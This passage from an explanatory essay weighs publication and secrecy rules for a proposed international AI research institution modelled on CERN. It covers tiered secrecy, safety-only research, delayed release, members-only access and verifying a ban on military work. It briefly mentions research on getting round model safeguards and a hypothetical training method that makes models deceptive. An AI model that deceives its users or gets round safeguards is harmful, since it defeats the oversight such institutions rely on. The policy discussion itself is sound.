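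The institution could make a hidden military programme harder to run by publishing every closed project's purpose, sponsor and share of computing power. It could also reserve a minimum share of its budget for open work. *Building CERN for AI* proposes reserving at least a quarter of the institution's resources for basic research on reliable AI, but some of that research could be secret.

The division also depends on managers being able to tell which research is dangerous. Juijn and colleagues put safety research such as interpretability in the lower tier, while MAGIC would vet everything. Both proposals favour research on systems that imitate human reasoning within fixed limits, so the same discovery might be public under one proposal and secret under the other. Neither proposal includes evidence of how often a safety technique also makes models more capable.

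Under CFG's plan, managers would assign each programme to a tier after a three-month trial, before anyone knew what its researchers would discover, so an open programme would need a way to withhold an unexpected hazardous result.

### Doing only safety research

An institution that studied safety without building frontier models could probably attract the widest membership. Rival governments all want AI systems that do what their users intend, and joining would not mean giving one another a new frontier model. The institution would still need money and equipment. Chatham House, a British think tank, lists data centres, powerful computers and a platform for sharing research openly among such a body's requirements.

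The main obstacle is access to other developers' models. Ho and colleagues point out that visiting researchers could copy a model's weights or learn how to reproduce it, so companies might refuse them access. Researchers could test a model for dangerous abilities remotely. Interpretability research requires access to the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest models.

Open-weight models make this easier than it looked in 2023. They are now close enough to the leading models for an institution to do a lot of useful interpretability research on models that are already public. Any laboratory with enough computing power could repeat the work, whether or not its government was a member. Testing the newest closed models would still require the companies' permission, and outsiders would find those results harder to check.

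*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that even joint safety research could spread dual-use technology, and recommends careful limits on membership. A better method for detecting when a model gives false answers is fairly safe to share, but a reliable way to get round a model's safeguards would clearly help an attacker.

Reliability research is the hardest case for CERN's ban on military work. Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use Claude for autonomous warfare partly because the model was not reliable enough. A safety institution that made such models reliable would remove that objection, and it could do so without accepting a military project or breaking the ban.

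A safety institution would also have little direct control over frontier development, because it could not make companies follow its advice on building safer models. Ho and colleagues add that the institution might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful. They suggest letting researchers work for both the institution and a company.

### Publishing after a delay

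A fixed delay before publication would give member states a head start, and everyone would eventually see the results. Governments would have a reason to pay rather than wait, and rivals would know when they would get access. But a rival that feared falling behind might not accept even a short delay.

Outsiders could easily check whether the institution released a registered result on time, but they could not detect a result it had never registered. An independent office could reduce this problem by recording each large training run when it began, along with a publication date for its findings.

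Delaying the release of frontier models would protect them for only a limited time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, the cost would fall by a factor of about 316 (10^2.5) in five years. Matching a model that had cost €1 billion to train would then cost about €3 million. Releasing the model after five years would add less to the danger, because many other groups could by then build a similar one.

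If the institution discovered that a common training method made models deceptive, other developers would need to know immediately. The institution could therefore publish safety findings at once and delay those that mainly made models more capable. This would work only for results that clearly belonged to one group. If a method made models both cheaper and easier to control, the institution would have to decide which effect mattered more.

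### Publishing only to members

Restricting results to members would give countries a strong reason to join. It could also let scientists in many countries check the work. But member governments that wanted military AI would still receive the results, and sharing a result with a government usually means that its armed forces can see it too.

Every additional member would also be another possible source of leaks. Suppose, for illustration, that each member had a 5% chance of leaking a given result in a year and that the risks were independent. The chance of at least one leak would be about 23% with five members (1 − 0.95⁵) and 64% with 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰). The real risks are unknown, but an institution that admitted most of the world could not expect its results to stay secret.

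A laboratory with few member countries would keep its secrets better, but rivals would see it as an alliance rather than a scientific institution, and some might set up a competing one. Non-members would also be unable to check its claims, just as they were unable to check much of Euratom's research.

Ho and colleagues' compromise is more attractive. Their Safety Project would publish safety findings and reserve only other valuable inventions for members, so members would still get something for their money and developers everywhere could use the safety work. But it again depends on separating safety from capability, and members would have a financial reason to call a useful finding an invention.

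### Banning military tasks but not later use

This is CERN's own rule, and an AI institution could keep it if it published its results or refused military requests on its own computers. The rule would suit neutral countries better than CFG's design. Countries with large armies could also join, because their forces would be free to use whatever the institution published.

The rule is easier to check than a ban on later use. Inspectors could examine who paid for a project, who proposed it and what the computers ran. They would still need to see confidential records, and Ho and colleagues warn that governments may refuse international inspections because rivals could learn their secrets. Automatic monitoring might reveal less, but every member would need to be convinced that its reports were accurate.

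CFG also wants its institution to develop tamper-resistant hardware to help verify how people use AI chips. The institution could test the hardware on its own computers first. Such hardware might show that a large training run had taken place and who had authorised it, but not that an officer had asked a civilian colleague to propose the project.

Safety findings need no special treatment under this ban on military tasks, since an army's interest in a finding does not make the research military. But civilian research could also produce hazardous results, so the ban has to be combined with some exception to the duty to publish. Each exception makes the ban harder for outsiders to check.

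An institution that does only safety research could manage to ban military work while keeping some results secret, because most of its work could stay public. A frontier developer would need to withhold its most important product, the model itself. Outsiders would then have to trust the institution not to put the model that armies most wanted to military use.

### What an institution loses without a duty to publish

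The biggest loss is independent checking. MAGIC is the extreme case, because no other laboratory could legally build a comparable model to test its claims. Its scientists would expand a model's abilities only after showing it to be "provably safe", but MAGIC would also decide whether the proof was good enough. It could publish a mathematical proof without the weights, much as OpenAI published computer-checked proofs from an unreleased model. Outsiders could then check the logic, but not whether the real system matched the proof's assumptions.

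CFG's *Building CERN for AI* offers partial substitutes for a duty to publish: published safety assessments, protection for whistleblowers and disclosure of what models can do, even during training. Managers could end a programme if its staff hid information without a clear security reason. The public would know much more about these models than about MAGIC's. But the institution would still choose what to reveal about its own work, so it should also give independent testers a permanent right of access.

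An institution without a duty to publish may also find it harder to hire. Juijn and colleagues want to attract leading scientists from AI companies and budget an average of €500,000 a year per staff member. A public laboratory can rarely outbid those companies, but it can offer researchers the freedom to publish. Upper-tier staff would give up that freedom, and MAGIC's scientists would also be unable to take similar jobs later.

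Limits on publication would hurt countries outside the institution the most. Under CERN's rule, a university can use the results even if its government has never paid a membership fee. The laboratory CFG proposes would still publish its safer models and most of its research. MAGIC would share its benefits among its members, and a country that refused to join would also lose access to AI chips.
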